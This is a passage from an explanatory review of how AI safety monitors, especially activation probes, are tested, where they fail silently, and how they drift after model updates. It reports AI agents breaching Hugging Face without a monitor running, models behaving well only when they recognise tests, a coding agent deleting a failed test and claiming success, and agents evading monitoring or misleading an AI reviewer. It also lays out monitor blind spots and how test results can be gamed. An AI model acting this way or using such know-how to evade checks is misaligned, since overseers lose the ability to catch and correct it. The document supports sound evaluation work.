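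Horizon is one of the cases behind the most striking number in this debate. Bajaj collected 36 AI incidents from court records, regulators' documents, company reports and other public sources, and classed 19 of them, or 53%, as silent. In these cases no monitoring alert went off, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The share varied a lot by type of failure:

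| Type of failure | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 |
| Safety and compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Model drift | 4 | 2 |
| Integration with other software | 10 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |

The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for evaluation failures. A broken test keeps producing plausible scores, without the error messages that an overloaded server produces.

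The finding that 53% of the incidents were silent is weak evidence. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second person labelled 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure every time, but didn't check which were silent. The evaluation failures are silent by definition, and without them the share drops to 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj chose incidents with documented harm, so the sample can't include failures that nobody has discovered yet. The figure also doesn't measure how often a probe misses something.

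Bajaj's distinction between two kinds of silent failure is more useful than the percentage. Some are failures the operator could not have detected with any available signal. Others are failures the operator could have detected but never installed the necessary monitor for. Bajaj puts most of the evaluation, drift and integration failures in the second group. The remedy for these is more monitoring, so the study only partly supports relying on monitors less.

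The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a failure that a missing monitor would have caught. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, a different system raised the security alert that led OpenAI to them. A monitor that isn't running has a recall of zero and a false-positive rate of zero, so the formula returns the original $p$. Partial coverage lowers recall in proportion. If a monitor runs on the activity that contains 80% of problems and catches 90% of those, its overall recall is 72%.

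### Explanations that satisfy a regulator

Developers also face outside pressure to show that they understand their models. In an article for the Wharton business school, Huang, an actuarial researcher, and Hooker, a statistician, describe how a company could satisfy such a demand without changing any of its decisions. They call this "interpretability arbitrage" and give an example from car insurance.

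Insurers often support a pricing model with partial dependence plots, which show how its predictions vary with one feature, such as the driver's age. To find the value for age 20, the tool changes the age in every customer's record to 20, leaves the rest of the record unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Many of the altered records describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with decades of driving experience. A dishonest insurer can manipulate the plot by changing the model's predictions for those records, without affecting any real customer.

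For example, suppose only 5% of the altered records describe plausible 20-year-olds, for whom the model predicts a cost of 150, and the insurer wants the plot to show the overall average of 100. It can adjust the model to predict about 97 for the other 95%. The average is then 100 and the plot looks neutral, but the insurer still charges real 20-year-olds based on a predicted cost of 150. Huang and Hooker report that a modification of this kind made a claims model look neutral on age while leaving its predictions for real policyholders largely the same.

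This shows that such a deception is possible, but not how often it happens. Somebody had to alter the model on purpose, and a probe reading activations from live traffic doesn't depend on data about customers who could not exist. A probe can still have a related weakness if its developer measures recall on artificial requests that real users would never write. Huang and Hooker want companies to keep their interpretability tools but treat the results as signals rather than proof, and to check the model's actual decisions for real groups of customers. They also warn that a board may approve a reassuring plot without approving the decisions behind it.

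### Judging the deployment instead of the mechanism

Konrad and colleagues also reject interpretability as the deciding test, but they start from the opposite worry. They argue mainly against people who want to keep AI out of medicine, lending or criminal justice until someone can explain what happens inside it. They agree that evidence about a model's mechanisms is relevant to deployment, but they call it the "open-box fallacy" to demand that this evidence settle the matter.

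Critics of relying on interpretability tools argue that permission should cover a specific use rather than the model as a whole, because a model may do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar, as the consultants found. They also argue that society already allows people to do dangerous work without anyone understanding how those people think. Hospitals and regulators let a surgeon operate because of her training, examinations and results, and they can hold her liable or withdraw her licence.

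For AI they propose six requirements. Permission should be limited to a particular domain, other people should be able to check the outputs independently, and somebody should monitor the system after release. A named party should answer for the system, the people it affects should be able to appeal, and the authorities should decide in advance what would lead them to withdraw permission. A deployment must meet all six, so excellent interpretability evidence could not make up for having no plan to withdraw the system.

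The proposal directly addresses load-bearing reliance, because no decision can rest on a single result. A probe could still contribute to monitoring. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues, which found a 53-point gap between researchers' ability to detect hazards in a model's internal representations and the model's output behavior. They take this gap to show that evidence about internals doesn't guarantee good decisions. But the gap is also a reason to run probes, because a monitor that reads activations might have caught warnings that were missing from the output.

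The surgeon comparison works less well for the problems that most worry AI safety researchers. A surgeon's bad results are usually visible, and a hospital can act on them before she harms many patients. A deceptive agent might produce good results until it did something catastrophic, when it would be too late to withdraw permission. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that behavioural tests have a related weakness. They cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that can do this may behave well only when it recognises a test.

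Meeting the six requirements could also create some false assurance. The scheme records whether each one is present and sufficiently documented. For monitoring, this means a statistically valid surveillance plan, which helps only if it includes a credible estimate of what the monitor misses. Surveillance plans are also scarce. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9.0% of the documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a prospective study of how the device performed after release.

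### Every monitor can miss silently

A defender of internal monitors can reply that the false-assurance argument is not specific to interpretability. The formula is the same whether the monitor examines activations, written reasoning or network traffic, and other checks have also failed silently. Bajaj describes a programming error in a widely used library for training language models. The error distorted a calculation during reinforcement learning while the usual measures of progress looked healthy. No monitor detected it, and a contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary behavioural tests found no misalignment partly because the model recognised them as tests.

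Discarding the internal monitor wouldn't help either, because in the earlier example that would return the probability of deception to 10%. A monitor with a recall of 50% is worth having as long as the developer knows that it misses half the cases and doesn't treat the absence of an alert as a reason to take bigger risks. On this view, the mistake is relying on any monitor more than its measured recall supports.

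This reply is good where developers can measure recall realistically. For misuse, testers can write thousands of harmful requests, and a reviewer can read a request that the probe passed and check whether it was harmful. In such settings, the case against probes amounts to a demand for honest figures, which developers can meet.

The reply is weaker for hidden deception. Developers have few confirmed real examples to measure recall on, and, as Nanda argued, failing to find misalignment inside a model is poor evidence that there is none. Having reviewers read a sample of unflagged transcripts doesn't solve this, because an internal monitor is most valuable when the deception doesn't show in the text, which is also when reviewers are least able to notice what the monitor missed.

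None of the studies described here observed a developer loosening a safeguard because a probe had flagged nothing, so the final step of the critics' argument is plausible but untested. Their objection to resting decisions on probes doesn't depend on that step. If a release is justified only by a probe flagging nothing, and nobody knows the probe's recall on the deception in question, then nobody knows whether the release is justified. To estimate that recall before a real incident, developers would have to create cases of the deception on purpose, using known interventions.

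## The case for relying on them only after tests with known answers

Some researchers argue that developers may rely on an internal monitor's lack of alarms only to the extent that the monitor has caught problems testers deliberately put in front of it. Until it has passed such tests, its alarms are still worth investigating, but nobody should treat the absence of one as evidence of safety.

Passing a test with known answers justifies relying on a tool only for the model, behaviour and setting tested. For example, a developer might show that a probe catches one version of a model trying to switch off logging in coding sessions, while flagging 1% of ordinary sessions. That would justify some reliance on the probe for that job, but not for catching an agent that lies to customers. The developer would also have to test the probe again after updating the model.

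*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) sets out a five-stage procedure of this kind. Before collecting any data, researchers write down what they are looking for and what would count as detecting it rather than something merely correlated with it. Doing this first matters because it is easy to look at a probe's scores afterwards and find some reading on which it worked. The researchers then extract candidate signals from the activations, intervene on the model to see whether those signals affect its behavior, and repeat the tests under changed conditions. They deploy a monitor only after these steps, with measured rates of misses and false alarms. Munigety ran the whole procedure on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, so the study demonstrates the method but is little guide to how today's monitors would perform.

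Testers have four main ways to get cases with known answers, or something close to them.

### Planting a behaviour

The most direct way to build such a test is to train a copy of the model to misbehave, for example by lying about its work whenever a certain phrase appears in the instructions. Testers run the copy on many tasks, some with the phrase and some without, and record what the monitor does. They know which sessions should contain the lie, so they can calculate the monitor's recall and false-positive rate. If the people operating the monitor don't know what the testers planted, as in the experiment Amodei cited, the test also shows whether they can find a fault nobody has described to them.

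Testers can also instruct an agent to misbehave instead of training it to, which takes fewer resources. They give it an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, such as copying out a password while it fixes a bug. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, favours this format because testers can establish with certainty whether the failure is present, in this case by checking whether the password left the system. Tests of text monitors draw on similar ideas. *Monitoring Monitorability* proposes three kinds, based on an intervention, on the model's process and on a property of the outcome. Some outcomes are harder to label because they often require judgement, such as whether an agent exaggerated its success, and every wrong label makes the measured recall less reliable.

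A lie planted by training may also leave different traces in a model's activations from a lie the model arrived at without such training, and more tests on planted lies cannot rule that out.

Results on artificial cases also depend heavily on how testers make the cases. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) examines monitors that are themselves language models. Before deployment there are no real attacks to test such a monitor on, so developers fabricate transcripts in which an agent does harm. AISI's red team varied the method of generating the attacks, which it calls the attack policy, and the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of the successful ones. A developer who happened to choose the easiest policy would have reported a miss rate of only 0.2%. AISI says that showing fabricated attacks are representative of harmful activity in deployment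 is an unsolved problem. The study tested text monitors, but developers testing a probe also need a source of harmful examples.

### Injecting a signal

Testers can also change the model's activations directly instead of eliciting the behaviour. For example, they can take a direction that they believe represents deception, add it to the activations while the model does something harmless, and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. They can start with a faint signal and strengthen it to find the weakest one that the monitor detects, and inject it at different layers and tokens to find places the monitor doesn't cover. This method is also good for catching engineering mistakes, such as a probe that reads the wrong component of a layer.

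It can't show that a model's own deception would resemble the injected signal, and it can easily become circular. A linear probe computes $s = w \cdot \bar{x} + b$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the activations. Suppose testers add a vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, at every token of the layer that the probe reads. The average moves by $\alpha v$, and the new score is

$$s' = w \cdot (\bar{x} + \alpha v) + b = s + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

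If the testers took $v$ from the probe by scaling $w$ to length 1, the score rises by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, which is always positive. A strong enough injection will then set off any such probe, even one fitted to random labels, so the testers have confirmed only the equation.

The circularity is usually harder to spot than that. Testers might calculate the direction $v$ separately, as the difference between average activations on deceptive and honest examples, but use the examples the developer used to fit the probe. The two directions will then tend to agree, and they will share any fault in the examples. If all the deceptive examples are role-play, both directions will partly represent role-play. The probe will pass the test but may still miss every other kind of deception.

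As a made-up example, suppose $w$ has length 1 and the alarm goes off when the score rises by at least 3. An injection of strength 5, in a direction whose cosine with $w$ is 0.9, raises the score by 4.5, so the probe passes the test. Real deception of the same strength, in a direction whose cosine with $w$ is 0.1, would raise the score by only 0.5, and the probe would miss it.

The test is informative only if the signal comes from a different method than the monitor did. Testers could use another team's examples, or take the signal from a model with a planted behaviour. They should also check that injecting the signal changes what the model does. Munigety tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. A sparse autoencoder produced dictionary entries that responded very strongly to particular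 names, but when Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right. The entries that were most selective for a name also tended to have less effect on the answer. When the prompts changed, the entries' effect on the answer could fall substantially even if they responded as before.

A monitor can use a signal even if the model itself ignores it, as long as the signal and the behaviour keep occurring together. But a clean correlation alone gives researchers little reason to expect that it will hold in a different setting.

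### Replaying recorded incidents

Planted behaviours and injected signals are both artificial. Developers who keep records of real incidents can instead test a monitor on those records and measure what share of the misbehaviour it catches amid the unrelated activity of a long working session.

Testing a text monitor on a past incident requires only the saved transcripts. An internal monitor needs activations, so the developer must have stored them or rerun the transcript through the version of the model that produced it. If that version no longer exists, the developer can run the transcript through a newer model, but that model will be reading about an incident that another model caused. The monitor might respond quite differently to the resulting activations.

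OpenAI tested its layered system partly on recorded incidents, and an incident is recorded only if somebody notices it. OpenAI had earlier reported that a monitor of its coding agents flagged everything employees had reported independently, along with some other cases. One reader objected that employee reports were a low bar because they didn't show how the monitor would handle an attack designed to evade it.

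Incidents are also scarce, and developers want to use them to improve the monitor. Once they have trained the monitor on an incident, a successful replay may show only that the monitor has learned that incident. A developer who wants to use incidents for both training and testing has to keep some out of training, which is hard to accept when there are only a few dozen.

### What a clean run of tests proves

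Suppose a monitor catches every one of $n$ test cases. Its true miss rate $m$ may still be above zero, because it could have been lucky. If the tests are independent, the chance of no misses is $(1-m)^n$. Statisticians commonly ask how large $m$ can be before that chance drops below 5%. Setting $(1-m)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ln(1-m) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $m$, $\ln(1-m)$ is close to $-m$, so $m$ is about $3/n$. With 95% confidence, the miss rate is below about 10% after 30 tests without a miss, below 1% after 300, and below 0.1% after 3,000. The 95% means that a monitor that missed 1% of such cases would pass all 300 tests only about one time in twenty.

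One miss in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%, and testers would need about 475 tests in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%. They also have to set the threshold beforehand and run harmless cases at that same threshold, because a monitor that flags everything will never miss.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. If testers write 30 scenarios and make ten small variations of each, the monitor may catch all ten or miss all ten. In the worst case, the 300 tests are only as informative as 30 independent ones, and the bound is 10%.

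The bound also covers only cases like the ones in the test, and this limits it more than the number of tests does. At the two extremes AISI found, 300 independent attacks from the easiest policy would produce no misses about 55% of the time, while a dozen from the hardest would produce at least one miss about 96% of the time. A small set of well-chosen attacks can therefore reveal a weakness that a much larger set could fail to show.

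Suppose a monitor's test cases resemble 80% of the harmful activity it will encounter, and nobody knows how well it detects the other 20%. If it catches every case in 300 tests, its overall miss rate could still be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. Catching every case in another 3,000 tests of the same sort would lower that figure only to about 20.1%.

### Auditing what the monitor let through

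The remaining method uses real traffic. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which human reviewers examine the activity that monitors flag as suspicious. An audit adds a random sample of the activity the monitors passed, such as OpenAI's 5% sample. Nobody has to guess what misbehaviour will look like, because the sample comes from the activity the monitor is supposed to cover. But the answers are less certain than in a planted test because they depend on the reviewer.

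Audits are good at finding common problems. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used an AI judge to score 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that published it. The judge looked for agents that oversold their success or weakened monitoring or review without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Of the public sessions, 1.8% contained severe overselling and 1.9% severe evasion of monitoring. At the 1.9% rate, a random sample of 300 sessions would contain almost six cases on average and have about a 0.3% chance of containing none.

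In Transluce's own traffic, the judge found severe evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions. If that figure is exactly zero, the $3/n$ rule puts the true rate below about 0.08%. But this bound covers only evasion that the judge can recognise, and Zhang had refined the judge's instructions particularly to avoid false positives in severe cases, which may have made it miss some real ones. The gap between the two sources is also a reason not to use an audit of one organisation's traffic as evidence about another's.

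Rare problems are much harder to find by sampling. Suppose a monitor has passed ten million sessions, including ten it should have caught. A random 5% sample would contain 500,000 sessions, but the chance that it includes any of those ten is only $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

The reviewer must also recognise the case. If a reviewer recognises each one with probability $q$ and the sample covers a share $f$ of the sessions, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is $1-(1-fq)^{10}$:

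| Share of sessions reviewed | Reviewer recognises every case | Half of cases | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 22% | 5% |
| 25% | 94% | 74% | 22% |
| 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 65% |

A poor reviewer who reads everything does worse than a perfect one who reads a quarter. The table's figures also favour the poor reviewer, because they treat the chances of recognising each case as independent, when a single blind spot could cover all ten.

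Anthropic had this kind of trouble when it used AI to search more than 140,000 transcripts for security incidents. According to Klain (2026), in *Confidently Incorrect*, a post on a software testing blog, the review missed the exact behaviour Anthropic was trying to detect. Claude had reasoned in writing that its environment was simulated, and this convinced the AI reviewer. The reviewer flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only Claude's commands and their results. A larger sample would not have corrected the error, but auditors could guard against it by judging part of the sample without the agent's own explanations.

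A clean audit also leaves recall uncertain when the events are rare. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing in those 500,000 sessions, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 6 misses per million sessions, or about 60 in the ten million. If the monitor caught 90 cases in the same period, its recall could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports face a similar problem with baggage screeners. They look at X-ray images for hours but see real bombs too rarely for an airport to judge how well they detect them. The rarity also makes screeners miss more, because people who seldom find anything become more willing to pass the next bag.

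Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a prohibited item into the image of a real passenger's bag during normal screening. The system records whether the screener notices the item, then gives the screener feedback. The airport gets a detection rate for working staff on real luggage, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would. Researchers have also used about 16,000 of these records to study how an image's properties affect detection.

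An AI developer could insert recorded harmful activity into the stream that a live monitor reads, without letting any agent do harm. This would test the whole system as it runs that day, including the threshold in use, any queue that drops data, and the people who respond to alarms. A laboratory test of the probe alone would leave most of that out.

However, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger point out in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some projected images look artificial, and they studied the effects in a simulated screening task with security officers. A screener who learns to spot badly inserted images can score well without getting any better at spotting bombs. A probe can likewise score well by detecting some oddity that all the test cases share because of how testers made them. Airports also can project only the threats in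 their image libraries, so good scores don't show how screeners would do with a new one.

### Claims for outsiders to test

A developer that tests its own monitor also chooses the tests, and AISI's result shows how much that choice can matter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside AI companies should try to verify or falsify the safety claims that developers make. The next day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

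- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to subvert.
- The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

The claim that no attempt ever happened is only as strong as the claim about detection.

In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn applied this approach to monitoring and proposed six claims for evaluators to test. The first three, coverage, capability and trust, determine how far evaluators can rely on a monitor that raises no alarm. Coverage means that monitors run everywhere the developer deploys its models internally. Capability means that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment. Trust means that the monitors themselves are trusted, which is uncertain because developers often build them from their own internal models.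 The six claims concern whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately. They do not cover containment measures such as sandboxes and blocking.

Evaluators would need different evidence for coverage, capability and trust. For coverage, they can compare a list of the places where models run with the monitors' logs, then plant a harmless test case in each place and check whether it reaches the monitors. The four methods and their error bounds apply to capability. Trust is harder to test, because a monitor that is itself a capable language model might recognise a planted case and behave well only then. A linear probe has an advantage here because it is a fixed list of numbers and can't decide to help the agent, but the activations it reads still come from a model that isn't yet trusted.

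### Cost, delay and teaching to the test

Testing on this scale takes money and skilled people. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. That is two years of one person's work at a single developer, and only one of the pilot's four subjects is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable. Random audits are expensive too. If an AI review cost ten cents a session, the 5% audit of ten million sessions would cost $50,000, and the 25% audit that would probably find one of the ten cases would cost $250,000.

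Defenders of conditional reliance can reply that the amount of testing should depend on how heavily an operator relies on the monitor. A tool that only suggests leads to investigators needs no formal test. A developer who wants to drop another safeguard because of a probe should have to produce evidence that the probe works. Munigety shows how to set a monitor once its error rates are known, using an imagined customer-service system in which 2% of answers are wrong, each missed error costs $50 and each false alarm costs 42 cents. Without a monitor, the errors in 1,000 answers cost $1,000. With the best monitor and threshold, the cost fell to $8.96. Munigety made up the prices, and the task was an easy one for a small model. But the best way of combining monitors changed with the prices and the error rate, so an operator who hasn't measured those can't choose well. The method is less useful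 for catastrophes, since nobody knows how often to expect one or what it would cost.

The objection that testing causes delay is only partly right, because a developer can switch on an untested monitor on the first day and investigate whatever it flags. Only decisions that rely on the monitor not flagging anything have to wait. Testing can also continue alongside development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside assessments be continuous, cover the monitoring of internal agents and produce detailed public reports at least quarterly. Still, a developer that holds back a wider release until the tests are finished may fall behind one that doesn't, and if the model changes in the meantime, some of the testing will be out of date.

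Teaching to the test is the most serious of these objections, because it can invalidate the statistics. The $3/n$ bound assumes that nobody chose the monitor for its results on the same $n$ cases. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a probe, each of which misses 1% of cases, and runs them all on the same 300 tests. Each version has about a 5% chance of a perfect score. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63%. The developer can then deploy that version and report a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, although the test result doesn't support that claim.

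Automation makes it easier to tune a monitor to its test cases by accident. Apollo Research says that most problems in building monitors amount to improving a score, and that this work is among the first that people can hand to automated agents. An agent could try thousands of versions overnight. Apollo also calls for a nearly unlimited supply of reliably labelled cases from sources that are easy to refresh, which would let testers use new cases for each final test. Testers could also keep those cases from the developer and draw them from several attack policies, including some that the developer didn't use.

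People outside the company can't interpret a pass unless they know how many versions the developer tried, who made the test cases, and which behaviours and settings the tests left out. Apollo Research obtained the right in its agreement with OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work.

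## Do blind spots vary from model to model, and can the variation be predicted?

A test with known answers applies to the version of the model that the testers used. Developers often compress their models to save memory, fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of examples) for new tasks, or replace them with successors. A probe keeps the weights it learned from the old version unless somebody refits it. One thorough round of tests could serve for years only if a monitor's blind spots stayed the same through these changes.

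### Frozen probes after an update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how model updates affect activation monitors on two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Duan built four kinds of linear probe, to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan fitted five versions of each on different subsets of the training examples. Duan then updated the models and scored the unchanged probes on the same prompts as before.

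Duan tested twelve kinds of update. Five were compression methods, which store a model's numbers less precisely. The other seven used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of changing all the model's weights. Six of these came from three add-ons, for following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal information, each tested both as a separate add-on and merged into the model. The seventh was a safety add-on trained on a compressed model.

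This produced 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe version. Before the main run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and an unusable probe as one with an AUC below 0.70.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, separate add-on | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
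| Fine-tuning, merged add-on | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Fine-tuning on a compressed model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The study is smaller than the number of combinations suggests, because it contains only 21 updated models and probes that read the same updated model tend to fail together. Still, the gap between compression and fine-tuning is very wide. It appeared in both models and remained when Duan varied the cutoff for a large drop between 0.03 and 0.07.

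The damage also depended on what the probe was for. These figures cover all twelve updates:

| Probe | Original AUC | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
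| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

The high-stakes probe shows why a developer shouldn't check AUC alone. Its median AUC fell by only 0.014, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by almost 12 points. The recall figures are rough because each probe was tested on at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two false alarms.

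Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-information probe was weak. First, it had to detect a narrow detail in otherwise similar texts, and fine-tuning may displace such details more easily than a broad theme like harm. Second, two of the seven fine-tuned versions had been trained specifically to handle personal information differently. Such targeted training can't be the whole explanation, because training a model to refuse unsafe requests left the refusal probe fairly stable.

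### How a working probe goes out of date

Duan's explanation is that the updated model still represents distinctions such as harmful versus harmless requests, but along a different direction in its activations, while the probe still measures the old direction.

A simple model of this comes from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Suppose the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two round clouds of the same size, and let $d$ be the distance between their centres divided by their spread. If an update turns the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$, the frozen probe keeps only a share $\cos\theta$ of that separation, and its AUC becomes

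$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that started with an AUC of 0.93 would fall to 0.89 after a turn of 35°, to 0.77 after 60°, and to 0.5, which is guessing, after 90°.

An update can also add the same vector $c$ to every activation, which changes every score by $w \cdot c$. The AUC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. If the scores have moved down, the probe misses more harmful requests and raises fewer false alarms, so an operator might think it had improved.

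If the signal has only moved, a new probe trained on the updated model should work about as well as the old one did before the update. Duan retrained probes for 42 combinations, and the median one recovered 98.1% of the lost AUC, so the information was still there in most of these cases.

### Repairing a probe without labels

Retraining requires labelled examples, but Duan found a repair that doesn't. It takes a set of unlabelled prompts, runs each through both the old and the new model, and fits a map $A$ that turns the new activations back into approximations of the old ones. The frozen probe then reads the translated activations. For a linear map,

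$$w \cdot (A x') = (A^{\top} w) \cdot x'$$

where $x'$ is an activation from the new model. A developer can therefore compute $A^{\top} w$ once and use it as the probe's new weights, with no extra work for each request.

Duan tried the repair on 216 combinations. In 105 of them, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and the repair succeeded in all of the other 111. Success was defined leniently, as regaining half of the lost AUC or getting back above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. The personal-information probe had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUC in these tests, and the best label-free map brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 originally. Performance got much worse when Duan scrambled the pairs of activations or used a random rotation, so the repair does depend on matching the two models prompt by prompt.

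In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found the same pattern in smaller models. The accuracy of frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted without labels restored it in all nine cases. A pure rotation corrected only about half of the drift, so the further training had distorted the activations as well as rotating them.

The repair has limits that these tests don't measure. The developer needs to have kept the old model, or at least its activations on the matching prompts. Since the map translates new activations into old ones, a perfect repair restores the old probe, including its blind spots. If fine-tuning has taught the model a new way to misbehave, the old activations may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

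### Studies that disagree about which probes are safe

The refusal probe was the steadiest of the four probes in Duan's ranking, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports substantial losses for refusal probes, which is a reason to keep them in future tests. Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's setup, with the same source of prompts for the refusal probe, on Qwen2.5-7B and a smaller version of it. After fine-tuning on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals, ordinary probes lost about 5 to 10 points of AUC on average (a point is 0.01). In Duan's repair tests, the refusal probe's median loss after fine-tuning was at most 1 point. A few layers that do very badly can pull the average far from the median, which may explain part of the gap. In both studies, compression did less harm than fine-tuning.

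*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives contrary evidence. It tested probes on four base models and two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on about 800,000 examples curated with a stronger reasoning model. These updates were much larger than Duan's add-ons, and they rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. Yet without retraining, the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. The results may differ because this study chose a good layer for each probe, whereas Duan counted all six layers, including bad ones.

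The size of the turn also didn't predict the change in AUC. By the formula above, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation in the models trained on reasoning examples. They kept 88% to 98%, probably because some of the movement was in directions that the probes don't measure. A developer who compares two versions of a model therefore can't conclude from a 30° turn that the probe has failed, or from a small turn that it still works.

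A probe's threshold can also become wrong while its AUC stays stable. On the models trained on reasoning examples, the unchanged probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests, up from 29–42%. A shift in the opposite direction would have caused the probes to miss harmful requests without any visible sign.

Monitors that read entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may go out of date even when the model's raw activations look stable. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning left the overall geometry of the raw activations largely unchanged but substantially changed the dictionary entries they produced. The study did not measure the accuracy of any monitor, but its finding is a reason to retest such monitors after fine-tuning.

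### What can be predicted before testing

Duan tested two claims that people may mean when they call blind spots unpredictable. The first is that nobody can tell which of a model's probes an update will damage. The second is that experience with one model doesn't help predict the blind spots of another.

For each combination, Duan tried to predict the loss of AUC from facts available before anyone tests the updated model. These included the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes were in the original activations. Duan compared these predictions with simple lookup tables, such as one giving the average loss for the same update, layer and monitor. Duan scored both by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the losses in the right order and 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the actual one. Duan decided beforehand to count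 a gain of at least 0.05 over the best table as a success.

| Left out of the training data | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

The damage was partly predictable for new updates and, narrowly, for new monitors. For a new model, the gain in prediction fell short of the preset margin.

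In the last row, the correlation for an unseen model was 0.669, the same as for an unseen monitor, so the small gain doesn't mean that prediction failed. The gain was small because a plain table of results from one model already ranked the losses in the other fairly well, which suggests that largely the same probes did worse in both. But with only two models, the predictor had to learn from one and forecast the other, so it couldn't learn how models differ. Two small models are also too few to show whether a third would follow the same pattern.

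Even a correlation of 0.7 is too weak to certify that a particular probe still works. Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which probes to retest first. When retesting was limited to 30% of the combinations, choosing them using the predictions found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did.

The predictor also forecasts only how much AUC a probe will lose, not which cases it will start to miss. A developer might learn that the personal-information probe is likely to get worse without learning whether it will miss passport numbers or home addresses. An operator would need that detail to cover the blind spots with another safeguard, but nobody in these studies tried to predict it.

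### Moving a probe to a different model

Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder than reusing it after an update, because separately trained models need not represent the same concept with the same direction. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the probes scored at about chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length.

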